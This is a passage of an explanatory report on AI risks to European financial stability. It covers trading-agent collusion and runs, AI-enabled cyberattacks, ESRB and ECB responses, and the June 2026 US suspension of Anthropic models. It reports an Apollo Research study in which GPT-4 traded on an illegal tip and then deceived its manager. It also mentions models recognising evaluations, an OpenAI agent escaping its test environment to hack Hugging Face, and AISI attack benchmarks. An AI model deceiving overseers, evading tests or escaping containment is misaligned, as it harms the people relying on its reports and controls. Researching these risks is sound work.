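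Together these results make it hard to dismiss collusion as a quirk of Q-learning. But collusion is also hard to predict, because it depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and whether the agents can communicate. Researchers fix all three in a simulation, whereas each firm in a real market makes these choices itself and usually doesn't disclose them.

Some evidence from real markets comes from outside finance. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations around the time pricing software became widely available. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted the software but not when only one had. The rise was gradual, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations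 had adopted the software. Collusion is also easier in petrol than in shares, since few sellers compete in one place and everyone can see their prices.

### Runs and herds

Collusion requires agents to hold back. A run is the opposite, because everyone rushes to act at once, and it is much closer to what the ESRB exists to prevent. Anand and colleagues, whose team includes economists at the ECB and Germany's central bank, simulated one in a mutual fund. Each investor in the fund is an AI agent that must decide whether to redeem its shares or stay invested. The fund's prospects, which the researchers call fundamentals, can fall into three ranges:

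- When they are weak, the fund fails whatever the investors do.
- When they are strong, the fund would survive even if everyone left, so nobody has reason to leave.
- In between, the fund survives if investors stay and fails if they run. Either outcome can be self-fulfilling, and theory does not say which one to expect.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed even when fundamentals were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and never sits on any stove again, even a cold one. A single default can be enough to cause the effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose that staying invested pays 1.20 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.08, while redeeming always pays 1. A program has learned the correct value of staying, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores later rounds.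 After one default, its estimate drops to 0.9 × 1.08, or 0.972, which is less than the 1 it would get by redeeming. From then on it redeems except when it experiments, and only those experiments give it new evidence about staying.

This resembles the flaw behind the second route to collusion. Both made the programs cautious, but the programs ended up richer in the trading game and poorer in the fund. Anand and colleagues stress that collusion benefits those who take part, whereas the redeeming investors trap one another in a result that is bad for all of them.

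The language models behaved quite differently. They never redeemed when fundamentals were strong. In the middle range they split. Some predicted that the others would stay and some that they would run, even though all of them were identical and had received the same instructions. This does not fit the simplest version of the worry about model uniformity, which is that copies of one model will all do the same thing. The disagreement arose where the theory the models were using gives two equally good answers, and their instructions favoured neither.

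When the researchers gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate information about fundamentals, the models formed more similar beliefs and tended to act alike. This makes them more predictable, as Anand and colleagues say, but it doesn't necessarily prevent runs, because investors who act alike can also leave together. Real investors nearly always have some private information, so this orderly behaviour may be the more realistic case.

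The working paper behind this research dates from 2025, so the language models it used are no longer the best available. A more capable model might be better at predicting what other investors will do. It isn't obvious that this would stabilise a fund in the middle range, though, because an agent that correctly predicts a run would sensibly get out first.

The main evidence that AI could steady markets comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* by Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System. They had language models take part in herding experiments that earlier researchers had run with people. In a simplified version, an asset is equally likely to be worth €100 or nothing, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at €50. If the first trader buys, everyone can infer that the trader's hint pointed to €100,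 and the price rises to €70.

A second trader then receives a bad hint. The good and bad hints cancel out, so the asset is worth €50 to this trader, who should sell at €70. Following the first buyer would be a mistake because the price already reflects what that buyer knew. People in such experiments often buy anyway, or decline to trade. Hansen and Lee found that language models relied on their own information more often than people did, and concluded that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by traders following the crowd.

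However, following the crowd can be profitable in versions of the experiment where the price adjusts too slowly to what earlier traders knew. In those versions, models could be led to follow the crowd when explicitly told to maximise profit, which is the instruction a trading firm is most likely to give. In other variations, the models showed some human-like biases, presumably learned from their training text.

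Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LLM agents do not replicate human market traders*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models into a laboratory market where groups of people reliably produce bubbles. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's fundamental value, with only a weak tendency towards a bubble.

These findings are consistent with the fund experiment because the games reward different behaviour. In the herding game, a rational trader usually ignores the crowd, since the price already reflects what others know. The last investor to leave in a run may get nothing, so even a rational investor has to consider what others will do. More rational traders could therefore make bubbles rarer without making runs rarer. The forced selling of August 2007 was closer to a run, so better judgement about share values would not have helped the quant funds much.

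### The simulated insider trader

The Brussels Times's description of the other experiment in Lagarde's speech matches a 2023 study by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. The researchers had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act as a trader at a fictional firm that was under pressure to perform. The model received a tip it had reason to think was illegal to use. It often traded on the tip anyway and, without being told to deceive anyone, gave its manager a different explanation for the trade.

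The experiment took place entirely in text, in a scenario that the researchers had designed to be tempting. It showed that such behaviour was possible in 2023, but GPT-4 is no longer a current model. Later work suggests that language models differ in how they behave. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) asked a range of models to act as the head of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to cover its debts. Some models were far more willing than others, and their willingness varied with incentives such as the expected profit and the strictness of regulation.

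Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, which makes newer models harder to test. A model's behaviour in a staged trading scenario, good or bad, may therefore differ from its behaviour at a real firm.

The false explanation matters more for market stability than the insider trading, which is mainly a problem of fairness. One dishonest agent wouldn't bring down a market, but firms and supervisors would rely partly on an agent's own account to find out why it sold. During a rapid fall in prices, they might have little other evidence.

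### What live markets have shown

Evidence from real markets that language models affect trading at all is recent and limited. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, used unplanned outages of ChatGPT as a natural experiment. Share trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just been in the news. Outages are a useful test because they have little to do with any particular company's prospects. The result implies that enough investors were consulting ChatGPT to affect trading volume across the market. But these were people using a chatbot to interpret news, and the study found a dip in volume, not a self-reinforcing fall in prices.

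The clearest example of software amplifying a fall in a real market is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which predates all of these models. US share prices dropped sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the episode to one large sale on a day when traders were already nervous. An investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

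High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. Others have since disputed how much this one seller mattered. If the regulators were broadly right, the program helped push the price down by following its owner's instructions, without any ability to learn. A modern agent might have noticed the falling price and stopped selling, or it might equally have seen everyone else selling and tried to finish first.

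## Has AI made cyberattack a threat to the whole financial system?

The evidence for Lagarde's argument about cyberattack is stronger than the evidence for her argument about trading agents, because researchers have tested frontier models on simulated company networks and measured how far their attacks got. The results support her claim that AI is making skilled attacks easier. Whether such attacks threaten the whole financial system also depends on how many firms share the same weakness, how long payments stop and what customers do in the meantime.

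### From one flaw to a frozen market

Most cyber incidents in finance have hurt only one institution. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note that accompanied its warning on the subject, points out that stability has relied on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and on coordinated attacks being expensive.

Attacks are more likely to hit several firms at once when the firms use the same technology. Banks run much the same operating systems, rent computers from the same cloud companies and build on the same open-source software, which anyone can use and a handful of volunteers may maintain. Suppose twenty banks each have a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, so that each is down three or four days a year. If the causes are unrelated, five or more banks will be down on the same day about once in 2,000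 years. If every outage comes from a flaw in software they all use, all twenty will be down on the same three or four days each year.

An outage at one large bank can leave healthy banks short of cash. Suppose Bank B can receive payments but can't send them, so other banks' money piles up in its account. Bank A was expecting €200 million from B by mid-afternoon and meant to use it to pay Bank C. A must now borrow the money or pay late, and if it pays late, C has the same problem. This can happen even if all three banks are solvent. The central bank can lend to A, provided the central bank's own systems still work.

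Failures in the systems that carry payments and complete securities trades are harder to work around, because firms can't easily switch to another system. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) cites two outages as evidence that operational trouble can spill into core markets. The Bank of England's payment system had an outage in 2023, and so did the ECB's TARGET services, which euro area banks use to pay one another, in February 2025. Both were technical faults, not attacks, and neither caused a crisis, so they are also evidence that the system can absorb a short interruption.

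A longer outage would put more strain on confidence and could turn a computer fault into a shortage of cash. Customers who can't log in can't tell whether their bank has a computer problem or a money problem, and customers of other banks may withdraw money in case theirs is next. Dealers who can't be sure that trades will be completed quote worse prices or stop quoting, so a fund that needs cash to repay its investors can't sell its bonds.

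If the attackers have altered records instead of just blocking access to them, banks may have to stay closed until they work out who owns what. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) take up the ESRB's concern in *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026). They write that disruption lasting several days, or hitting several institutions at once, could reach the wider economy.

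AI mainly affects the start of this chain. Adrian and colleagues worry more about the scale of attacks than about new kinds, because AI can find and exploit flaws in common software faster and across many more targets. The later steps would be much the same after a burst pipe in a data centre, so backups, alternative payment routes and emergency lending would help whatever the cause.

### The race to patch

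Large programs nearly always contain unnoticed flaws. A researcher who finds a serious one usually tells the maker privately and gives it time, often 90 days, to write a fix, called a patch. Firms that use the program then test and install the patch. Attackers who learn of the flaw have to build a working tool that uses it, called an exploit, and prepare it for use against many targets. This used to take skilled people days or weeks, which gave firms a chance to install the patch first.

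The ESRB thinks this time is disappearing. It writes in the note that current frontier models can reportedly cut the period between an exploit's first use and its widespread, fully automated use from weeks to hours. This goes further than the forecast in The Brussels Times because it describes something models can reportedly do already. But nobody has measured such a change in attacks on banks, and the ESRB acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited.

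A bank that needs ten days to test and install a patch is safe if attackers need three weeks to exploit the flaw. If they need one day, the bank is exposed for nine days. Even if the bank patches twice as fast, it is exposed for four days.

More discoveries also mean more patches. If a bank's staff can safely install ten critical patches a week and twelve arrive, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches about fifty after six months, or five weeks' work. The ESRB fears that such firms will have to choose between leaving serious flaws open and installing patches they have barely tested.

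Hasty patching also creates systemic risk, because a faulty patch that every bank installed overnight could cause the outage they were trying to prevent. The ESRB cites estimates that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. The ESAs suggest that firms look into automated patching for high-risk systems, with testing and a way to undo a bad update.

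A flaw in one program doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of a bank's payments, because banks divide up their networks and limit what each user can reach. Adrian and colleagues also think AI is less effective against software built for a single firm. But banks have a lot of old or specialised code that few human attackers know how to read, and the same researchers observe in the same note that AI can find flaws in such code.

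### Warning ESRB/2026/3

The ESRB's General Board adopted its warning on 25 June 2026 and published it on 7 July. The accompanying press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), disclosed that the ESRB had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. Between the two ratings, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI followed with its own cyber models, also under restricted access.

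The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) uses a narrower definition of frontier AI models than usual, covering only general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence. The ESRB found that these models are a source of systemic risk because they can find flaws, build exploits and carry out whole attacks with much greater speed and accuracy than earlier models. It also found that no fully effective framework exists for dealing with the risk if it materialises at many institutions at once. It expects the strain to appear in four areas:

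- **Time.** Firms have to patch complex systems quickly without breaking them.
- **Defenders' abilities.** Security teams need to test their systems, and detect and respond to intrusions, against attackers who use frontier models.
- **Concentration.** Firms depend on a few AI providers, which in turn depend on cloud companies and widely used software.
- **Authorities' abilities.** Supervisors' expectations, stress tests and crisis plans have to keep up with the models.

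The ESRB also sees AI widening some existing inequalities. Attackers benefit immediately from cheaper tools, while defenders have to keep services running, follow regulations and wait for suppliers. Large banks can hire specialists that small ones can't afford, and the weakest firm may endanger the others. Europe also depends on models developed elsewhere.

The warning is "of a general nature" and names no single addressee. The ESRB wants public and private operators to review their defences, especially around major payment and settlement systems. It asks supervisors to check that those systems are protected and that firms' boards are paying for the work. It also asks all ESRB members to consider the models in their own policies. Nobody has to report back, because an ESRB warning, unlike a recommendation, doesn't require anyone to act or explain why they haven't. The ESRB committed to reassessing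 the risk every quarter.

"Severe" is a judgement, and the ESRB doesn't attach a probability to it. Its note describes three invented scenarios, also without saying how likely they are. In one, criminals rob small banks and cryptocurrency firms. One bank fails, and worried customers move their deposits to larger banks. In another, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks and central banks for a long time, while the financial system keeps running normally. The whole system suffers severe disruption only in the third, when a hostile state attacks payment and settlement systems during a disinformation campaign.

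The third scenario would happen only if the state obtained a frontier model, European intelligence misjudged its target, and the payment systems' backup arrangements failed. The attacker would also have to want a collapse. Most criminals don't, because they need working payment systems to collect their money. They could still cause a collapse by accident, for instance by disabling a supplier without realising how many banks relied on it.

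### The 32-step test

Lagarde's example of a 32-step attack comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In its simulation, "The Last Ones", a model must take over an entire corporate network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Models released at the end of 2025 | Completed 34% of the test on average, or about 11 steps |
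| Claude Opus 4.6 | Completed 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

The 34% is the ESRB's figure. The results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the last two rows come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Lagarde's summary is accurate, but the models completed every step in only some attempts. With ten attempts each, the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance, since a model that succeeds half the time would quite often score either three or six.

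The results also depend on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance kept improving as this limit was raised, with no sign of levelling off. Some attempts may therefore have failed only because the models reached the limit. AI companies have also released stronger models since the spring, so the table is better read as a minimum for what the best models can do now.

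However, the simulated network was an easy target. It was small, the models started with access to it, and no defenders were watching. The models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI says it can't be sure Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The absence of defenders matters a great deal in an attack this long. If a model never failed a step but defenders had a 5% chance of catching it at each one, it would get through all 32 steps about 19% of the time. If that chance were 10%, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. But an attacker who tried fifty banks at those odds would have a more than 80% chance of getting through at least one. Good defences at each bank therefore don't guarantee that every bank stays safe, although one break-in is far from a systemic crisis.

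AISI also tracks how long a security task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which implies slightly less than a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which implies almost a sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, succeeding so often on the longest tasks that the test could no longer measure them properly. Only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so the recent trend is uncertain.

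Evidence from actual attacks is thinner. Adrian and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's findings that activity by attackers using AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, and that the average time intruders needed to spread from the first computer they broke into fell to 29 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attackers, and neither figure isolates the effect of frontier models. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the UK finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said current frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost.

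### What supervisors have done

The ECB summoned large banks to an urgent meeting in May. It planned to encourage US banks with access to Mythos to share what they had learned with European banks that lacked access, FStech reported in *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

In June, Lagarde said the ECB had tested 109 banks against a major cyberattack scenario and that they had fixed most of the weaknesses it found, the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported in *拉加德警告AI對金融穩定構成巨大風險*. The number matches the ECB's 2024 cyber-resilience stress test, which assumed the attack had already succeeded and tested how each bank would respond and recover. That test is still useful because restoring a database is much the same whether a person or an AI agent damaged it. But it took place well before Mythos, and a bank that can recover on its own might struggle if the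 other 108 needed the same specialists and suppliers at the same time.

Some of the problems from 2024 were still unresolved this summer. On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of significant banks and told them to deal with these problems without delay. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. The immediate priorities were faster patching, better detection and checks on third-party providers. Over the longer term, she wanted banks to replace outdated technology and improve their ability to recover. She also advised them to assume that attackers would get past their outer defences.

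Most of these measures are microprudential, since each bank writes a plan for its own systems. The ECB has promised to compare the plans, which could be more useful for macroprudential purposes. The comparison might show, for example, that forty banks intend to buy the same defensive tool, or that they all expect the same company to help them recover. To free up staff for the work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The delay is sensible for the banks, but it leaves supervisors with older data during a period the ESRB considers especially dangerous.

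Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the ESAs oversee the third-party providers that matter most to EU finance. They have asked relevant providers how they are handling frontier models and plan to include AI threats in their 2027 examinations. This addresses the shared weakness more directly than a letter to any bank can, although the ESRB cautions that official registers of suppliers may miss open-source components and companies further down the supply chain.

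At the end of August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 countries, ranked AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate threat to the global financial system. Its chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, gave this assessment in a letter to G20 finance ministers, according to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026). He warned that many countries have no system for managing how their financial firms deploy advanced models. He also cited a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident is evidence that an agent can do damage outside a simulation, though the company it hacked was not a bank.

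The agreement between the FSB and the IMF is less telling than Stanciuc thinks, because they did not reach their conclusions entirely independently. The ESRB and the IMF staff both rely heavily on AISI's tests and Anthropic's disclosures, and Bailey had asked Anthropic to brief the FSB. If those few sources are wrong, the authorities will all be wrong together.

The ECB returned to the subject in its November Financial Stability Review with a special feature by Wendelborn (2026), *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. According to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), the ECB concluded in the review that more capable AI is widening cyber risks. The European Banking Authority, one of the three European Supervisory Authorities, recommended stronger defences and better recovery planning.

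### The encryption everyone shares

Banks can choose different AI models, cloud companies and software, but nearly all rely on the same few methods of cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). The companies had already told the US government.

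The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and affects algorithms now in use, but it also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

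Even with those limits, this exposure is shared to an unusual degree. A bank can patch a flaw in one program on its own, but it can't change its encryption unless the banks, customers and payment systems it deals with support the new method too. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to the post-quantum standards to the first half of 2027. In July, citing progress in quantum computing, Buch had told banks that adopting post-quantum cryptography might take longer than their other security work but "must start now". The December findings make that work more urgent.

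Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news, although nobody had reported an attack. Fear of a weakness can evidently move a market before anyone exploits it. Bitcoin is an extreme case because its owners have little protection besides cryptography. A bank depositor also has a legal claim on the bank, deposit insurance and usually a way to reverse a fraudulent payment.

### Will AI favour defenders in the end?

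The ESRB expects frontier models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as it believes earlier technologies did. It therefore disagrees with optimists mostly about how long the dangerous period will last. It expects defences to improve gradually over the next few years.

The optimists' case is strongest for flaws in widely used software, because one patch from the maker protects everyone who installs it. According to Adrian and colleagues, Anthropic used Mythos Preview in its own tests to find thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that was 27 years old. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code before releasing it. AISI's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for security mistakes in their live research platform, and they describe the results as valuable in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

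Similarity between models is a danger in markets, but it could help defend against cyberattacks. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model finds 80 of them. If defenders use the model first and the program's developer fixes all 80, an attacker who later gets the same model will mostly find flaws that have already been fixed. The attacker would need a better or different model to find many of the other 20. Early access therefore helps defenders a lot, but only if developers patch the flaws before attackers get a similar model.

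AI has most clearly sped up the search for software flaws. Somebody still has to write each patch, test it and install it on systems that can't go offline during the working day. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may not keep up with the reports, and some old systems have no maker left to fix them. Firms also keep adding code that contains new flaws.

Adrian and colleagues add that firms have too little incentive to do this work. This too is an externality, because a small payments company pays the full cost of security that also protects the banks connected to it. Better AI tools would make the work cheaper, but the company would still pay for all of it. Even if defenders as a group gain an advantage, attackers can look for the bank or supplier with the weakest defenses.

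## What happens if Europe loses access to frontier models?

European banks that use frontier models mostly rent them from American companies, so their access depends on what the US government allows. In June 2026, the government showed how quickly it could end that access.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive covering its two newest models: Claude Fable 5, which was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it switched them off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

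The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. It required a licence to supply the models to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that he cited two legal authorities, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. Lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" requirement. The Commerce Department can impose one by writing to a single company, without publishing a general rule first.

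It isn't clear that the law allows the order. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a company has exported anything when somebody abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. According to the Miami Herald, export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, which is how most people use AI models. In a letter to Lutnick, the Office of Rep. Liccardo described the order as a significant new use of export-control powers (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the decision but complied the same evening, so even a strong legal case wouldn't have kept a bank's service running that weekend.

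Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company said the example it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. This is Anthropic's account; the administration had not publicly given its reasons when News Times described the letter.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", the company told Fortune (2026). The permission covered named organisations and their foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*. Fable remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any more, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable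 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable to customers the next day. Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

These dates support most of what Lagarde said in October, but her reported account of Mythos needs a correction or an explanation. The Brussels Times reported her as saying that access remained limited to organisations vetted by the US administration. This matches the terms of 26 June, which the government replaced four days later. If Mythos was still restricted in October, the June licence requirement was no longer the reason. Anthropic may have restricted access out of caution about its strongest cyber models, or under an understanding with the government. A European bank seeking access would have to persuade Anthropic in the first case and the US government in the second.

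### What were the "90 minutes"?

Lagarde had already cited the episode in a speech in Venice in June. In the English version of Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU: Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI*, she says access to the leading models was "suspended for 90 minutes" over the weekend.

The models were unavailable for more than two weeks, so this can't be how long the suspension lasted. Lagarde also couldn't have thought the suspension was over, because both models were still unavailable when The Next Web (2026) reported her speech on 17 June.

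She probably meant that access ended *within* 90 minutes, either of the order's arrival or of some warning. Ninety minutes after 5:21 p.m. in Washington was 12:51 a.m. on Saturday in Venice, which fits "over the weekend". The English article is a machine translation from Italian, and another odd phrase nearby describes AI companies as concentrated in "a single country" within a single jurisdiction. She presumably meant a single US state, California, since the Italian word *stato* can mean either. The 90-minute reading is likely but not certain, because Anthropic's statement gives the time the order arrived but not the time the models went off.

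Losing access to a model with 90 minutes' notice would be more worrying for a bank than a 90-minute outage, because most banks can wait out the outage but few could move an important process to another model in that time. The order reached Anthropic late on a Friday evening in Europe, so European firms had a weekend to react before markets opened. They then went about twelve working days without Fable.

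### How a cut-off would reach finance

The damage would depend on how easily firms could replace the missing model. In June they had good alternatives, including Anthropic's older models and its American competitors' models. Fable and Mythos were newly released, so few banks could have built essential processes around them. News reports of the order dealt mainly with law and security, and do not establish whether any European bank had to stop a process.

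Losing access could stop more processes once firms have handed work over to AI agents. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 alerts about suspicious payments each day, of which an agent clears 1,500 and staff review 500. If the bank loses the agent and staff manage 700 a day by working late, the backlog grows by 1,300 a day. After twelve working days it reaches 15,600, or about 22 days' work at that pace. Meanwhile the bank must either hold the payments, leaving the recipients short of cash, or release them and risk helping criminals.

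Banks could also lose money through their borrowers. In a speech in Vienna on 14 September, Lagarde predicted that within a few years AI would be clearing bank payments, dispatching trains and screening goods at borders, so a withdrawal of access would "reach every sector at once" (Stan, 2026, *Lagarde: Europe must build its own AI or risk being cut off*). A haulage company that couldn't get goods through customs might miss a loan repayment even if its bank used no AI. Lagarde was describing a future economy that depends on AI far more than Europe's does now.

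There is firmer evidence that security teams can lose their tools. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, and the government restored Mythos to selected defenders first. But nobody has shown that attackers gained from the defenders' loss of access. A criminal who had been misusing Mythos through an Anthropic account lost it too. Defenders fall behind when attackers can use another model, such as one that was stolen or built by a hostile state, and defenders don't have an equally good replacement.

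The most distinctly systemic danger is that many firms would switch to the same substitute. If half of Europe's banks used provider A and a quarter each used B and C, the chance that two randomly chosen banks shared a provider would be 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or about 38%. If A closed and all its customers moved to B, the chance would rise to about 63%. B's workload would triple, so it might slow down or ration access, and half the banks would be using a model they had done little testing on. They could all discover the same flaw in the same week. This scenario is conjecture, and the June order was too brief and narrow to test it.

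Counting providers also overstates the alternatives. Lagarde said in Vienna that the United States produced 59 notable AI models last year, China 35, and France and the UK one each. The United States also hosts three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and Europe 5%. A bank with contracts at three American companies is well protected if one of them fails, but the US government has authority over all three.

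### Which remedies could work, and how soon?

In November 2025, months before the cut-off, Lagarde called on Europe to diversify its suppliers, avoid single points of failure and keep a minimum of its own computing capacity (The Irish Times, *EU missing the boat on AI, Lagarde warns*, 2025). These measures differ greatly in cost and in how soon they would help. The times in this table are rough estimates.

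| Remedy | Time needed | Main cost | If the US blocks one provider | If the US blocks all its providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit plan with a manual fallback | Months | Trained staff and regular drills | Works, but slowly | Works, but slowly |
| Second American supplier | Months | Testing and maintaining two systems | Works | Fails |
| Open-weight model on computers the bank or a European company controls | Months to two years | Hardware, specialists and weaker performance | Works | Works until the model is out of date |
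| European frontier models and computing capacity | Many years | Hundreds of billions of euros | Works | Works, if Europe can still buy chips |

An exit plan sets out how a firm would keep a service going without its supplier. EU rules on third-party providers already require such plans for critical functions, but a plan is of little use if the staff who used to do the work have left. Firms can keep some of those staff and have them do the job by hand a few times a year, which is tedious but fairly inexpensive.

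A standby supplier can be worth paying for even if a cut-off is unlikely. Suppose losing a model costs a bank €500,000 a day, or €6 million over twelve working days, and a tested standby costs €300,000 a year and would prevent the whole loss. The bank should buy the standby if the yearly chance of such a cut-off is above 5%. If the interruption would also cost other firms €6 million, the threshold falls to 2.5% when their losses are counted. A bank that puts the chance at 4% would therefore decline, even though the bank and the other firms would be better off overall if it bought the standby. This gives supervisors a reason to require more backup than banks would choose for themselves, and to check that the banks haven't all chosen the same standby supplier.

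The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone can download and run it. A government can stop future versions but can't easily recall a copy already on a bank's own machines. But open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones, and many of the strongest are Chinese, so a bank would have to check carefully for hidden weaknesses. A model that is a year behind may be good enough for sorting documents or payment alerts, but it would be a poorer substitute in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newest model.

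Data centres on European soil alone wouldn't have solved the problem in June. Lutnick's order covered foreign persons wherever they were, so an American company running Fable on servers in Frankfurt would have had to switch it off there too. Europe's access depends on who controls the model and the computers. European-owned computing capacity running open-weight models would offer some protection long before Europe had a frontier model of its own.

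Full independence would be slow and expensive. Lagarde put Europe's data-centre gap at as much as €600 billion over ten years. If that is the cost of closing it, the EU would need €60 billion a year, or about a third of one percent of its annual output, excluding the cost of developing models. The EU has plenty of expertise, with about 6% of the world's people but up to 15% of its researchers, according to Lagarde in Geneva in August, but money is harder to find. Vasques and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU*, reported her argument that European companies rely heavily on bank loans, while capital markets remain divided along national lines. The EU is negotiating laws to integrate these markets, but member states still disagree about centralised supervision.

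### Would mutual dependence prevent a cut-off?

Cutting Europe off would also hurt the United States. Its AI companies would lose customers, and buyers elsewhere would look for suppliers they could trust. Europe could also retaliate, since the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The events of June offer some support for this view. American security experts objected to the order within days, and the government withdrew it in under three weeks.

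Self-sufficiency could also do more harm than the cut-offs it is meant to prevent. Suppose European banks had to use domestic models that made them 10% less productive. A complete stoppage of twelve working days every five years would make them lose about 1% of their working time, so the loss from using domestic models would be about ten times as large. Lagarde made a related argument in November 2025, when she said that Europe should aim to use existing AI widely instead of trying to overtake the leading models, according to Eunews.

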